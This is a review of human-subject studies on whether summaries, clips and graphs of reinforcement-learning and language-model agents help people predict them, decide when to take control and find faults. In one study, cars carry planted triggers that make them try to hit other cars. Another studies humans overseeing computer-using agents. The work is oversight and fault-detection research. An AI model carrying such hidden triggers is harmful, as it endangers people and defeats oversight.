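People can also predict actions without knowing the goal. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) collected comments from people watching an agent learn to cross a grid. One observer said, "It is trying to avoid the ice," which would help predict the agent's path on a new grid with ice in different places. Another described a fixed pattern of moves, "1 down, one right, then 2 down one right," which gives the exact next move but may be useless on a new grid. The researchers classified 23 comments as about the agent's goals and 50 as about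 how it made decisions.

Neither Huber and colleagues nor Septon and colleagues asked people to predict actions. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested both whether people could predict an agent's actions and whether they understood how it made decisions, although they didn't test summaries. Their 124 participants watched an agent make 14 decisions in a simple strategy game, predicting each one before seeing it, and then described how the agent made its decisions. People who saw both saliency maps and reward breakdowns gave better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). But prediction accuracy varied widely from one decision to another, and no group clearly improved over time. Later decisions may have been harder, which could have hidden some learning.

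In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), saliency maps didn't clearly help people predict a Pac-Man agent's behavior. People who saw the maps were right 58.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for people who saw only screenshots. People could match the maps to the game situations they came from, so they had understood something about what the agent was looking at.

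## Deciding when to take control from a robot

Someone can know an agent's goal, or know that it is better than another agent, and still not know when to step in. A safety driver in a self-driving car has to judge each traffic situation separately, and may leave the car alone when it can't handle the situation or grab the wheel during a maneuver that is unusual but safe. Huang and colleagues (2018) ran two studies on whether it helps people avoid both mistakes to see the agent's critical states, in which a few actions have much higher Q-values than the rest.

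### From a summary to a take-over decision

The argument applies to a supervisor who knows the task well, has watched the agent's critical states and approves of what it does in them. When the choice of action matters, this person should leave the agent alone if the situation resembles one of those states, and take control if it doesn't. Suppose a car's critical states include pedestrians on crosswalks but not pedestrians who cross elsewhere. A passenger who has seen these states should trust the car at a crosswalk and be ready to brake when someone steps into the road somewhere else.

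The advice to take control assumes that an agent will act badly in a state it wrongly considers unimportant. This is more plausible for Huang and colleagues' agents than for most, because their training method rewards an agent for acting as randomly as it can wherever this barely reduces its reward on the task. If such an agent wrongly estimates that a state is unimportant, it will choose among many actions, including bad ones. Many other agents always take the action with the highest Q-value, even if its lead is tiny, and that action may well be the right one.

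The advice to leave the agent alone depends on the person having seen what it does in its critical states. In the driving study, the researchers recorded 10,000 steps of each policy and kept the 10% with the highest importance. They sorted these into ten groups of similar states and showed the most important state from each group, so participants saw ten of each policy's 1,000 critical states. The cutoff was a percentage, so every policy had 1,000 "critical" states regardless of how much it had learned.

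### Pong summaries with one planted error

The first study used Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The researchers didn't train any agents for it. They put together summaries by hand so that each had at most one error, and divided 72 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk among six groups:

| Group | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| Correct | Critical states with the right actions |
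| Missing state | The same, without the state in which the paddle must move up at once |
| Slightly needless state | An added state in which the choice matters only a little |
| Needless state | An added state in which the choice doesn't matter |
| Wrong action | A critical state in which the paddle moves the wrong way |
| Statistic only | A statement that the policy wins 95% of the time |

Before seeing any of this, participants looked at six test states and said whether a particular action was critical in each. They agreed on two, in which the ball had almost reached the paddle. After seeing the summary, they said whether they would take control in each of the six.

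Compared with the correct group, people who saw the robot take a visibly wrong action trusted it less, were less willing to deploy it and thought it needed more help (p < 0.0001 for each). They also chose to take control more often in one of the two critical test states (p = 0.05) and in another state where the choice mattered only slightly (p < 0.01). The extra take-overs in the less important state suggest that the error made people distrust the robot in general, not only in situations like the one they had seen.

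Neither a missing state nor a needless one significantly lowered people's ratings. People who saw these errors tended to take control more often in the two critical test states than the correct group did, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11).

The missing-state group offered the best test of the argument. Its members had seen the agent handle a state like one of the two critical test states, but nothing like the other, so they should have taken control only in the unfamiliar one. Huang and colleagues don't report whether people treated the two states differently. If people had simply become uneasy about the agent, we would expect them to take over more in both.

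The correct group had the opposite problem. Almost half of these participants chose to take control, even though they had seen the agent act correctly in states similar to both critical test states. They may have doubted that a few pictures proved much, or been unwilling to rely on a machine at an important moment. The researchers describe no penalty for taking over needlessly, so participants lost nothing by being cautious.

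The groups were also very small. If they were equal in size, each had 12 people, so "almost half" would be about five, with a 95% confidence interval of 15% to 72%. People who knew only the 95% win rate tended to take control more often than the correct group, but with so few people, this is weak evidence that the summary reassured anyone.

### Noticing what a summary leaves out

Huang and colleagues suggest that people gave the agent the benefit of the doubt because Pong is simple, and so overlooked the missing state. They also acknowledge that omissions are hard to notice in general, because people have to work out from a few examples which other states the agent would treat as critical.

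Even a perfectly logical viewer would often learn little from an omission. Let p be the viewer's initial belief that the agent hasn't learned the importance of some scene, such as a red light. Let c be the share of the critical scenes it has learned that fit into the summary. If the summary is equally likely to include any learned scene, and never includes an unlearned one, then the viewer's belief after seeing no red light should be

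$$P(\text{not learned}\mid\text{absent})=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)(1-c)}$$

Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hasn't learned to handle red lights, and the summary shows ten of the 30 scenes it has learned. If none of them includes a red light, the viewer's suspicion should rise only to about 14%. If the summary showed 27 of the 30, it should rise to about 53%. An omission is therefore informative only when the summary is nearly complete and the viewer knows it. Participants who ignored the missing Pong state may have been sensible, since they had no indication that the summary was complete.

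People also tend to overlook omissions for psychological reasons. *Fault Trees* (1978) describes an experiment with diagrams listing reasons why a car might fail to start. Each diagram had four to eight branches, such as "battery charge insufficient", including one for "all other problems". Leaving out a common cause should have made people consider "all other problems" more likely, but they were quite insensitive to the omission. Most adults know several reasons why a car won't start, but a passenger looking for gaps in a driving agent's critical states has to think of a much longer list.

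Huang and colleagues propose showing additional states, critical or not, to correct people's mistaken guesses about the agent. For a red light, this would mean showing the car driving through it, so that people see a wrong action instead of an omission. This works only if someone knows to include the red light.

### Two highway policies

The second study used policies that the researchers had trained. Each steered a car past slower traffic on a simulated highway but could not control its speed, so many crashes were unavoidable. Policy A trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed about once per 700 steps. Policy B trained for 3,000 iterations and crashed about once per 640 steps. More importantly, B failed in a few simple traffic situations that A had learned to handle.

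The study had sixty participants in three groups. One group saw the ten critical states of each policy, another saw how each policy acted in random states, and the third watched a one-minute rollout of each policy. Everyone judged both policies. For nine test states, seven of them critical, participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to take control.

Across the seven critical test states combined, the effect of policy quality on these ratings depended on what people had seen (p = 0.005). Those who had seen critical states were more likely to take control from B than from A (p = 0.001). Neither of the other groups distinguished significantly between the two policies. Since random states are the more demanding comparison, this is good evidence that the choice of states mattered for these two policies.

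The exact p-value may be inaccurate. The reported statistic, F(2,777), is consistent with an analysis of all 840 ratings that adjusts for how willing each person was to take control overall. Such an analysis doesn't adjust for some people reacting more strongly than others to the difference between the policies, which can make the p-value too low. It also seems to ignore differences between the test states, and that can make the p-value too high. Without the individual ratings, it isn't clear which problem matters more.

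The differences in stated trust were weaker. People who saw critical states tended to favor A on all five questions, the rollout group did so less consistently, and the random-state group rated the policies about equally. But on the question about trusting the robot, the interaction between the policy and what people had seen was not significant (p = 0.1), and follow-up tests on the ratings found no significant preference for A. The exception was a question about whether participants agreed with what the robot treated as crucial, which was analyzed only for the critical-states group. Their ratings of A and B differed significantly (p = 0.01).

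People could have preferred A without identifying any particular failure. Two of B's critical states were needless, and on average B's critical states showed simpler traffic than A's. A viewer might reasonably conclude that an agent that treats easy situations as critical is a poor driver.

### Whether people located the failures

Huang and colleagues first define appropriate trust as taking control only in critical states that the robot probably can't handle. In the driving study, they define it as trusting A more than B. Someone could trust A more than B and still take control in the wrong states.

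The researchers name two of the test states in which B fails and A succeeds, the fifth and the seventh. Someone who had located these failures would be much more likely to take control from B in those two states, and the difference between A and B would be smaller elsewhere. Someone who was generally wary of B would be somewhat more likely to take over everywhere. With invented ratings, the two people can produce the same overall result:

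| Viewer | Extra willingness to take over from B, states 5 and 7 | Extra willingness, other five states | Average over seven states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has located the failures | 1.75 points | 0 points | 0.5 points |
| Is generally wary of B | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |

The significant results come from all seven states combined, so they can't distinguish between these viewers. A figure in the paper, reprinted in Huang's thesis, breaks the ratings down by state, but the only difference it marks as significant appears to be the combined result. The researchers report no significant difference for the fifth or seventh state alone, and they don't test whether the gap was larger there than in the other five. They describe people in the critical-states group as "consistently" more willing to take control from B, which sounds more like general wariness.

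The study provides no clear evidence that people located B's weaknesses, but with 20 people per group, it might have missed a real difference in a single state.

### More trust in both policies

People who saw critical states were also less willing to take control from either policy than people who saw random states or a rollout. The overall effect of what people saw was significant (p = 0.006). Huang and colleagues present this as a benefit, because critical states raised trust and helped people adjust it to the policy's quality.

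The extra trust may have been justified for A, at least in the two states that the researchers say it handles, but it could have been harmful for B. If the reduction in take-overs also applied to the fifth and seventh states, the summary made people less likely to step in where B fails. This could have happened even though people distinguished between A and B. Suppose, again with invented ratings, that people who saw random states rated their willingness to take over at 3.5 for both policies, while those who saw critical states rated it at 2.5 for A and 3 for B. The second group would have distinguished between the policies better, but would also have been less willing than the first to take over from B, the worse policy.

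Whether fewer take-overs are an improvement depends on how many of the avoided ones were needless. A useful score would separate how often people took control when the agent was about to fail from how often they did so when it wasn't. A summary that lowers both rates equally has made people less likely to take control, but no better at recognizing when they need to. The driving study reports neither rate.

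Later papers sometimes cite the work for the broader claim. Lage and colleagues, for instance, say it shows that summaries "facilitate trust". The study supports that, but people can trust an agent more without getting better at judging when to intervene.

### A test of finding one faulty lane

Few later studies have measured take-over decisions after a policy summary. In the most direct one, Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this"*, start by describing when taking over is worthwhile. A person who takes control pays a cost c, for effort or delay, and drives for the next h steps. For a single decision in state s, taking over is worthwhile if

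$$V_{\text{person}}(s)-V_{\text{agent}}(s)>c$$

where the first value is the total reward expected if the person drives for h steps and then hands back control, and the second is the total expected if the agent continues. This adds something that the argument from critical states leaves out. An agent may be about to make a mistake, but taking over helps only if the person would do sufficiently better.

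Their experiment used a four-lane simulated highway. The car drove well in three lanes, but in the leftmost lane it switched to a crude policy that repeated one action, either speeding up or slowing down. Each participant saw a summary of five episodes, which the researchers selected by training a simple program to imitate the agent from those episodes alone. A candidate summary S scored higher if this program, f, gave high probability to the agent's actions a in a separate set of recorded states:

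$$\text{Score}(S)=\frac{1}{|\tilde D|}\sum_{(s,a)\in\tilde D}\log P_{f}(a\mid s)$$

Here D̃ is the separate set. A search algorithm combined and replaced episodes to find summaries with high scores. Some participants saw a high-scoring summary and others a low-scoring one.

Participants then answered ten questions, each showing two paused driving scenes, and chose the scene in which they would take over. Five questions had a right answer, because the car was about to act badly in one of the scenes. The 160 participants did better after the high-scoring summary (p = 0.02) and were more likely to choose scenes with the car in the left lane.

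This design tests more directly than the 2018 studies whether people can locate a failure. Participants had to choose one scene from each pair, so being generally wary of the car couldn't raise their scores, and guessing would be right half the time. Real supervisors have a harder task because nobody tells them that one of two moments needs their attention.

The comparison was also easy, because the study had no group that saw random episodes and none that saw no summary. The high-scoring summary may have been no better than ordinary footage, or the low-scoring one may have misled people. Menkes and colleagues also don't report how much left-lane driving each summary contained. If the high-scoring summary showed the car making mistakes in the left lane and the low-scoring one didn't, the result would repeat the Pong finding that people respond to a visible mistake, but wouldn't show that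 they can infer a weakness from what a summary leaves out.

The score that Menkes and colleagues tested is also a slightly odd choice, because it gives a correct prediction on an empty road as much credit as one in an emergency. They themselves argue that a good summary for take-over decisions shouldn't try to convey the whole policy, since it hardly matters if a car changes lanes for no reason on an empty road. They left two other scores for later experiments, including one meant to favor situations where the outcome is uncertain.

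In an earlier pilot study, participants saw a summary and tried to pick out the same agent from several with different policies. If the summary contained a collision, they tended to choose scenes with collisions, regardless of the agent's speed or lane changes. One crash can apparently distract people from the patterns that would let them recognize when the agent needs help.

### Other evidence about when people step in

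*Should I take over?* (Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues, 2019) tested whether telling people a car's limits directly, rather than leaving them to infer those limits, helps them decide when to take control. In a driving simulator, 28 people watched videos of a partially automated car in city traffic and pressed a button when they thought the car could no longer cope. One group had first read about the car's functions and limitations, as in an owner's manual, and the other had received no information. The information didn't appear to help people decide correctly. The study was small and didn't test a policy summary, whose examples may be easier to remember than a manual. Still, it suggests that people who have read about a car's limits may not recognize them on the road.

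Other studies come close to testing reliance but measure something else. Qian and Unhelkar (2024) give the example of a nurse deciding when to rely on a robot assistant, but they tested only whether people could predict the behavior of a block-sorting robot. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) asked people to give feedback to a grid-world agent and then judge its updated policy from different kinds of demonstration. In *MILE* (2025), people watched three sample runs of a robot, then supervised it and could take over at any time. Everyone saw sample runs, so the study can't show whether seeing them improved people's decisions.

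Studies of live supervision suggest that people rely heavily on what they see the robot doing. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices looked for clear signs of trouble, such as a robot that had stopped. A more experienced participant gave a robot stuck against a wall 10 to 20 seconds to free itself. Waiting that long is reasonable for a slow robot exploring a building, but not for a car about to hit something. A policy summary would be most valuable for failures that give little warning.

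The eight people in *Q-OIL* (2026), who had experience controlling robots remotely, also tended to step in when a simulated robot's progress stalled. The researchers compared each correction with what the robot would have done, using a separate estimate of how good each action was. By this estimate, the person's action was better in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections.

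## Finding faults and judging behavior in unfamiliar conditions

A developer checking an agent before release must work out which situations to worry about, whereas a person deciding whether to take over from an agent already has a particular situation to judge. To test whether summaries help developers with this, researchers build agents with known weaknesses and ask people to identify those weaknesses. Some also ask people to predict how an agent will act in conditions it rarely or never met in training.

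### Three frogs with different weaknesses

Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, compared how well different kinds of clips reveal an agent's limitations. They trained three agents to play Frogger. The optimized agent saw cars at a moderate distance that the researchers had tuned for good play. The high-vision agent saw cars from much farther away, which made it so cautious that it often ran out of moves. The fear-water agent lost 10,000 points for dying in the river, twice what it could earn by reaching the far side. It never jumped onto a log, so it stayed on the near side until a car hit it or it ran out of moves.

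| Agent | Average level reached | Lives lost in the river | Lives lost to cars | Lives lost by running out of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 |
| High-vision | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 |
| Fear-water | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 |

The counts cover 2,000 games per agent. The researchers chose clips from these games using four properties:

- **Frequency:** how often the agent visited a state.
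- **Certainty:** how consistently it chose the same action there.
- **Value:** whether the agent expected more future reward from this state than from any state it could reach next (a local maximum), or less (a local minimum).
- **Sequence:** a likely path from a local minimum to a local maximum, which shows the agent getting out of difficulty.

They measured certainty with a version of entropy. If the agent took action *i* in a share pᵢ of its visits to state *s*, and N actions are available, its uncertainty there is

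$$\xi(s)=-\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

This is 0 if the agent always did the same thing and 1 if it chose all the actions equally often.

The study compared eleven kinds of summary. Most had four clips of about five seconds each, either all of one kind or split between opposites, such as common and rare states. The researchers recruited 82 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and analyzed data from 77. Each person saw six kinds of summary, with the three agents side by side. The instructions called the agents "players" so that people would think of them as human. Participants marked the parts of the screen where each player needed more practice. They also rated whether each player could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help.

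Sequeira and Gervasio then measured how far each group's answers differed from the agents' actual records, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the greatest possible mismatch). The table gives results for eight of the eleven summaries. The last two columns show how well people judged the three agents relative to one another.

| Clips shown | Where the optimized agent needs practice | Where the high-vision agent needs practice | Which agents reach advanced levels | Which agents need help |
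|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local maxima | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Local minima | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Half maxima, half minima | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Common states | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Rare states | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half common, half rare | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One clip of each of six kinds | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One long sequence | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

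The same kind of clip could help people answer one question and badly mislead them on another. Clips of common states gave people an accurate impression of which agents reached advanced levels, but the least accurate impression of which agents needed help. Clips of local minima made all three agents look like failures.

Sequeira and Gervasio recommend mixing good and bad moments. The summary that mixed common and rare states did well on all four measures, and it doesn't need Q-values. But the one that mixed maxima and minima gave people the least accurate idea of where the optimized agent needed practice. The summary with one clip of each kind did poorly overall. The researchers suspect that so much variety confused people, and they point out that half of its clips showed rare or uncertain moments, which made the agents look worse than they were.

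These comparisons are only a rough guide. The researchers found that the kind of summary often changed people's answers (p < 0.01), but they did not test whether one kind was significantly more accurate than another. They also scored each group's answers as a whole. If half of a group blamed the road and half blamed the river, the group could match an agent that struggled equally with both, even though nobody had noticed both problems.

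The fear-water agent shows how hard it is to define a correct answer. Sequeira and Gervasio report that people misjudged where this agent needed practice whichever kind of summary they saw, with divergences of 0.44 to 0.80. They say its real difficulty was jumping onto logs. However, they measured where an agent needed practice by where it died, and this agent never died in the river because it never went in. A participant who correctly said that it needed practice on the river would therefore have counted as wrong.

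This agent's scores for overall ability are no more informative. People's ratings diverged from its record by 0.98 or 0.99 after every summary, but the agent reached level 1 and lost all three lives in every game. The researchers' measure compares the spread of the ratings with the spread of the results, and when the results don't vary, it is close to 1 whatever people answer.

### A flaw that a whole game didn't reveal

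People may suspect that an agent is faulty without knowing what the fault is. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) tested whether people could recognize a faulty agent and whether they could identify its fault. It used two agents that played Space Invaders, a game in which a ship shoots at descending aliens. The researchers hid the ship from one agent, so that agent couldn't tell where its ship was.

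Sixty people watched each agent play one full game, chosen so that both agents dodged every bullet and cleared every alien. Thirty-six people picked the faulty agent, 19 picked the healthy one and five couldn't tell. Nobody correctly identified which of four objects the faulty agent couldn't see, though seven or eight people would be expected to get both answers right by guessing. They may have ruled out the correct object, the agent's own ship, because an agent that plays well seems unlikely to have lost track of it.

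Participants then saw ten still images per agent, selected using the policy's entropy to identify notable decisions. Each image appeared next to a second one in which the agent would have acted differently. For half of the participants, a program generated the second image by changing the original as little as possible. For the other half, the second image was the most similar real frame from a library of 25 million. In the faulty agent's generated images, the ship always stayed where it was in the original, because its position did not affect the agent's actions.

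| Second image | Picked the faulty agent before | Picked the faulty agent after | Named the flaw after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Real frame | 63% | 47% | 17% |

The real frames often differed from the original in several ways at once, and participants found them confusing. The fall from 63% to 47% could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Elsewhere, the paper says the real frames significantly improved people's choices, which contradicts its own counts.

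The generated images helped, since 18 of 30 people named a flaw that none of them had found before. The selection of states probably contributed little, because both groups saw the same original states. No group saw the ten stills alone, so the study didn't measure how much an ordinary summary would have revealed.

### Steering an agent into rooms it rarely visits

Selecting better clips doesn't help if the agent never ran into difficulty while the researchers were recording. If an agent always starts in one room and walks straight to its goal, a summary of the recordings can't show how it would behave in the rooms it never entered. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, tried to solve this problem by creating new footage.

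The method starts the agent normally and pauses it at a random moment. A separate exploration policy then controls the agent for a fixed number of steps, moving it somewhere it wouldn't usually go. The agent's own policy takes over again, and viewers see what it does from there. Placing the agent directly in random states instead might put it in some that are impossible to reach in practice. For their experiment, the researchers wrote an exploration policy by hand that could bring the agent to any reachable position with equal probability. A complex environment would need a learned exploration policy, which might miss some areas.

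The experiment used a grid of four connected rooms. All participants came from Mechanical Turk and watched ten clips. One group saw random clips of the agent starting in its usual room. Another saw clips containing the states where the policy had the lowest entropy, a version of the critical-state method. A third saw clips that began after the exploration policy had moved the agent. Everyone then answered ten questions about the agent in the same grid with different starting positions.

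Each participant did one of two tasks. In the behavior task, the agent began in a room from which it usually failed, and participants chose which of three videos showed what it did next. One of the wrong videos showed a policy that always succeeded, and the other showed a visibly different kind of failure. In the performance task, participants predicted whether the agent would reach its goal.

| Clips shown | Behavior task: people | Behavior task: correct | Performance task: people | Performance task: correct |
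|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 | 4% | 19 | 63% |
| Critical states | 10 | 15% | 17 | 64% |
| After steering | 10 | 36% | 21 | 69% |
| Expected from guessing | | 33% | | 50% |

On the behavior task, people who saw the steered clips did significantly better than those who saw either baseline (one-sided p < 0.05), but barely better than guessing. The baseline groups did so badly because what they saw misled them. Every random clip started in the room where the agent performed well, so viewers presumably expected it to succeed elsewhere too and picked the successful video. The steered clips seem to have corrected this impression without teaching people how the agent failed. This is disappointing because the steered clips covered the whole grid, including the room in the questions, so participants mostly had to remember what they had seen rather than extrapolate.

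The three groups didn't differ significantly on the performance task. Frost and colleagues suggest several reasons why people generally did poorly. Mechanical Turk workers have little experience with such agents and little time to study them. Some seemed to assume that an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere, or that it always acts the same way in the same state.

The design of the performance task may also have hidden a benefit. It used two agents, one that succeeded only from the top-left room and one that succeeded only from the bottom-right. The ordinary clips all started in the top-left room, so they showed the first agent succeeding and the second failing. A viewer who assumed each agent would get the same result from every room would be wrong about three of the four rooms for the first agent but right about three for the second. On the behavior task, the same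 kind of assumption led to the wrong answer every time.

Viewers of the steered clips also had a lot to remember. The ten clips covered four rooms, so viewers saw each room only two or three times and had to keep track of which starting points led to success. With about 20 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real gain of five or six percentage points.

None of the groups did well on this task. If the questions covered the four rooms equally, someone who always predicted failure would have been right 75% of the time, more often than any group. The method can only show how the agent behaves in places it can reach in the training environment. Frost and colleagues don't expect the method to help if, for example, the rules of movement change everywhere.

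### Letting people request the clips

A developer who suspects a particular fault could search for it directly with *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2024), which finds clips that match a description. In the highway version, users choose from menus how a clip should start and end, such as "lane 1, behind another car" and "lane 4". They can also specify what should change or stay the same in between. The menus allow about 30,000 different requests.

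The system translates each request into temporal logic, a formal language for describing how things change over time. For example, a user might want clips that start in a state φₛ with condition φ_c true, in which φ_c later stops being true, and which end in a state φₑ:

$$(\varphi_s\wedge\varphi_c)\wedge F\neg\varphi_c\wedge FG\varphi_e$$

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", F means "at some point" and G means "from then on". If φₛ is "in lane 1", φ_c is "behind a car" and φₑ is "in lane 4", the clips show the car starting behind another vehicle in lane 1, getting clear of it and finishing in lane 4. The system finds clips by searching recordings of the agent's driving, so a user who requests a situation missing from the recordings gets none.

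People without training in logic could mostly use the menus. In a test, 38 participants answered six questions that asked them to match requests with videos or descriptions. On four of the questions, about 90% answered correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip.

The fault-finding study was much smaller, with thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning. They examined cars that drove normally until a trigger changed their behavior. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five watched up to 40 clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. As a warm-up, they picked one car's trigger from a list of four. All eight ASQ-IT users found it by requesting clips of each possible trigger in turn. The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV users had to wait for the triggers to appear, and mostly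 chose the one they had seen most often.

For the main task, the researchers told participants that a second car sometimes tried to hit other cars, and asked what triggered this. The trigger was being in lane 2 directly above another car on the screen. Both groups watched the same two videos of the fault and suggested triggers, then used their own system to check them. An exact answer earned 3 points, and a partly right one earned 1. At the first stage, participants could also earn 2 points by including the exact trigger among several suggestions.

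| Group | Average score before checking | Average score after checking | Exact final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQ-IT | 1.0 | 1.88 | 4 of 8 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1 of 5 |

The final scores don't establish the clear advantage that Amitai and colleagues see for ASQ-IT. With so few people, a difference between four out of eight and one out of five could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.56 by Fisher's exact test). HIGHLIGHTS users also had more correct initial hypotheses, as Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, a proposal for a new benchmark. That doesn't show that HIGHLIGHTS helped, because people suggested these triggers before using either system on the faulty car. The warm-up may have influenced them, or the HIGHLIGHTS group may have included more people who were good at the task.

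Four of the five HIGHLIGHTS users had the right trigger in mind after the first two videos, but only one kept it as the final answer. Five ASQ-IT users thought of it at some point, and four of them submitted it. HIGHLIGHTS users could not search for cases to test their ideas, and one said that "watching the same behavior again and again would not help my confidence." HIGHLIGHTS also tended to select moments close to a crash, and participants complained that the clips left out what led up to it. A summary can therefore suggest the right trigger without providing the evidence to confirm it. This would fit Amitai and colleagues' suggestion to begin with HIGHLIGHTS and then use requests to investigate.

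The comparison favored ASQ-IT in one respect, because the trigger combined a lane with a position relative to another car, and users could choose both from the menus. Participants in the earlier test had asked to specify speed and distance, which the menus didn't offer. If the car had misbehaved above a certain speed, ASQ-IT users might have found it much harder to check their ideas, and the menus might even have led them to the wrong causes.

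Developers can find more faults if they can examine every decision. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, replaced ten of a driving agent's decisions with bad ones and asked seven developers to find them. With a system that gave the reasons for each decision and let developers change what the agent had seen, they found 61 of 70 (87%), compared with 66% with simpler text explanations. The study did not test a policy summary, which might not show any of the ten bad decisions, and it had no group that examined the decisions without explanations. Examining every decision also takes far more effort per minute of driving.

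These studies can't be ranked because each used different agents and faults. Rachum and colleagues note that no human study has compared several methods on the same controlled set of faults. They plan to have a language model diagnose and repair faulty agents using different methods, including HIGHLIGHTS, and to score each method by how well the repaired agent performs. They have published the design but no results, and they acknowledge that what helps a language model may not help a person.

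### Summaries of what language-model agents did

Recent studies of fault-finding mostly involve agents built on large language models, which browse the web, write code and produce long logs. The summaries in these studies cover one run rather than a whole policy, so they can help people see what went wrong but not where else the agent might fail.

In *DiLLS* (2026), 12 developers investigated why a team of such agents had answered questions incorrectly. Each developer spent up to 20 minutes each on two failed runs, one with the raw log and the other with a three-layer summary: the overall plan, the actions taken for each part of it, and the details of each action. They reported an average of 3.67 failures with the summary and 2.25 with the log (p < 0.05). The gain was especially clear for bad plans and skipped steps, which are hard to see in a log because the plan and its execution may be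 far apart.

However, the researchers don't describe an independent list of the failures in each run, so some of the additional reports may have been wrong. Developers also agreed with each other more when they used the summary. With the summary, 58% of the failures found in a run were reported by all three people who examined it, compared with 20% with the log. They may have agreed because they were finding real problems, but the summary also labeled steps as failed, so they may all have copied the same labels.

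A summary can also make errors harder to find. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three 12-person studies of how people check the work of agents that operate a computer. One study compared three ways of summarizing a run. Participants found errors at the lowest rate with a flowchart of the agent's process, which they also liked least. In the last study, people found errors faster with a redesigned interface, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but according to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), the interface improved their confidence more than their accuracy.

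## Charts, graphs and written summaries tested by questions

Flowcharts and written summaries can describe an agent's whole policy or a single run. They condense many situations into a few groups, so a bad grouping can misrepresent the agent.

### Building a policy graph from recorded steps

The method in Topin and Veloso (2019), *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, starts from a record of steps, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. Yes-or-no features describe each state. The algorithm discards steps in which the current policy would act differently and sorts the rest into groups by action. It then checks whether any feature still makes a large difference to the agent's expected future reward within a group *c*. The importance of a feature *f* is

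$$I_f(c)=(q_0-q_1)\sqrt{p_0\,p_1}$$

Here q₀ and q₁ are the average expected rewards in the group's states without and with the feature, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the group's states in each category. If the absolute value of this number exceeds a threshold, the algorithm splits the group by that feature. It repeats this until no important features remain. Each group becomes a node, and the probability on an arrow is the share of recorded steps that lead from one node to the other.

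In one of Topin and Veloso's test problems, an agent has to make item 1, which uses up items 3 and 4. Making item 3 also uses up an item 4, so the agent has to make item 4 twice. Item 2 is useless. The agent loses one point for every action except the last.

| Useful items the agent holds | Action | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | Make item 4 | −3 |
| Item 4 | Make item 3 | −2 |
| Item 3 | Make item 4 | −1 |
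| Items 3 and 4 | Make item 1 | 0 |

There are eight unfinished states, because the agent may or may not hold item 2 in each row. Sorting them by action gives three groups, one of which combines the two rows where the agent makes item 4. If the states in this group are equally common in the record, the importance of item 3 within it is (−3 + 1) × 0.5 = −1, and the importance of item 2 is zero. With a threshold of 0.5, the algorithm splits the group by item 3. The finished graph is a chain of four nodes leading to the goal. Item 2 doesn't affect the grouping, so a reader can tell that the agent ignores it.

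Topin and Veloso used a threshold of 1 in their own tests, which would not split this group. The graph would then have a single "make item 4" node, with 50% arrows to "make item 3" and "make item 1". A reader would think that an agent starting with nothing could sometimes finish in two steps, which is impossible. Readers can therefore be wrong about what happens next even when a graph gives the right action in every state.

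In computational tests, the graphs stayed small as the number of states grew from 32 to more than a billion. With records of 10% of the states, the algorithm was right more than 93% of the time about which features mattered to the agent. These tests measure how well a graph matches a policy, but not whether people can read it.

### Predicting a car's next action from a graph

A later experiment did test whether people could read such graphs. McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022), in *CAPS*, compared Topin and Veloso's graph with one by Zahavy and colleagues, which illustrates its nodes with pictures, and with their own. Their method groups similar states from at most 500 recorded steps and labels each group with phrases supplied by the user, such as "high up on the left slope". It chooses the set of groups C that minimizes

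$$\zeta(C)+\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}H(c)+\alpha|C|$$

The first term measures how badly the graph's transitions predict future reward. The second is the average entropy of the agent's actions within a group. The third adds a penalty for each node to keep the graph small enough to read.

The test used Mountain Car, in which a car at the bottom of a valley must reach a flag on the right-hand hill. The engine is too weak for the car to drive straight up, so it must rock back and forth to build speed. It can accelerate left, accelerate right or coast. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a still frame and a graph, and picked the node that matched the frame. The researchers then revealed the correct node and asked for the car's next action. A fourth group saw no graph and was asked only for the next action.

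| Graph | People | Found the node | Predicted the action | Got both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | | 3% | |
| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

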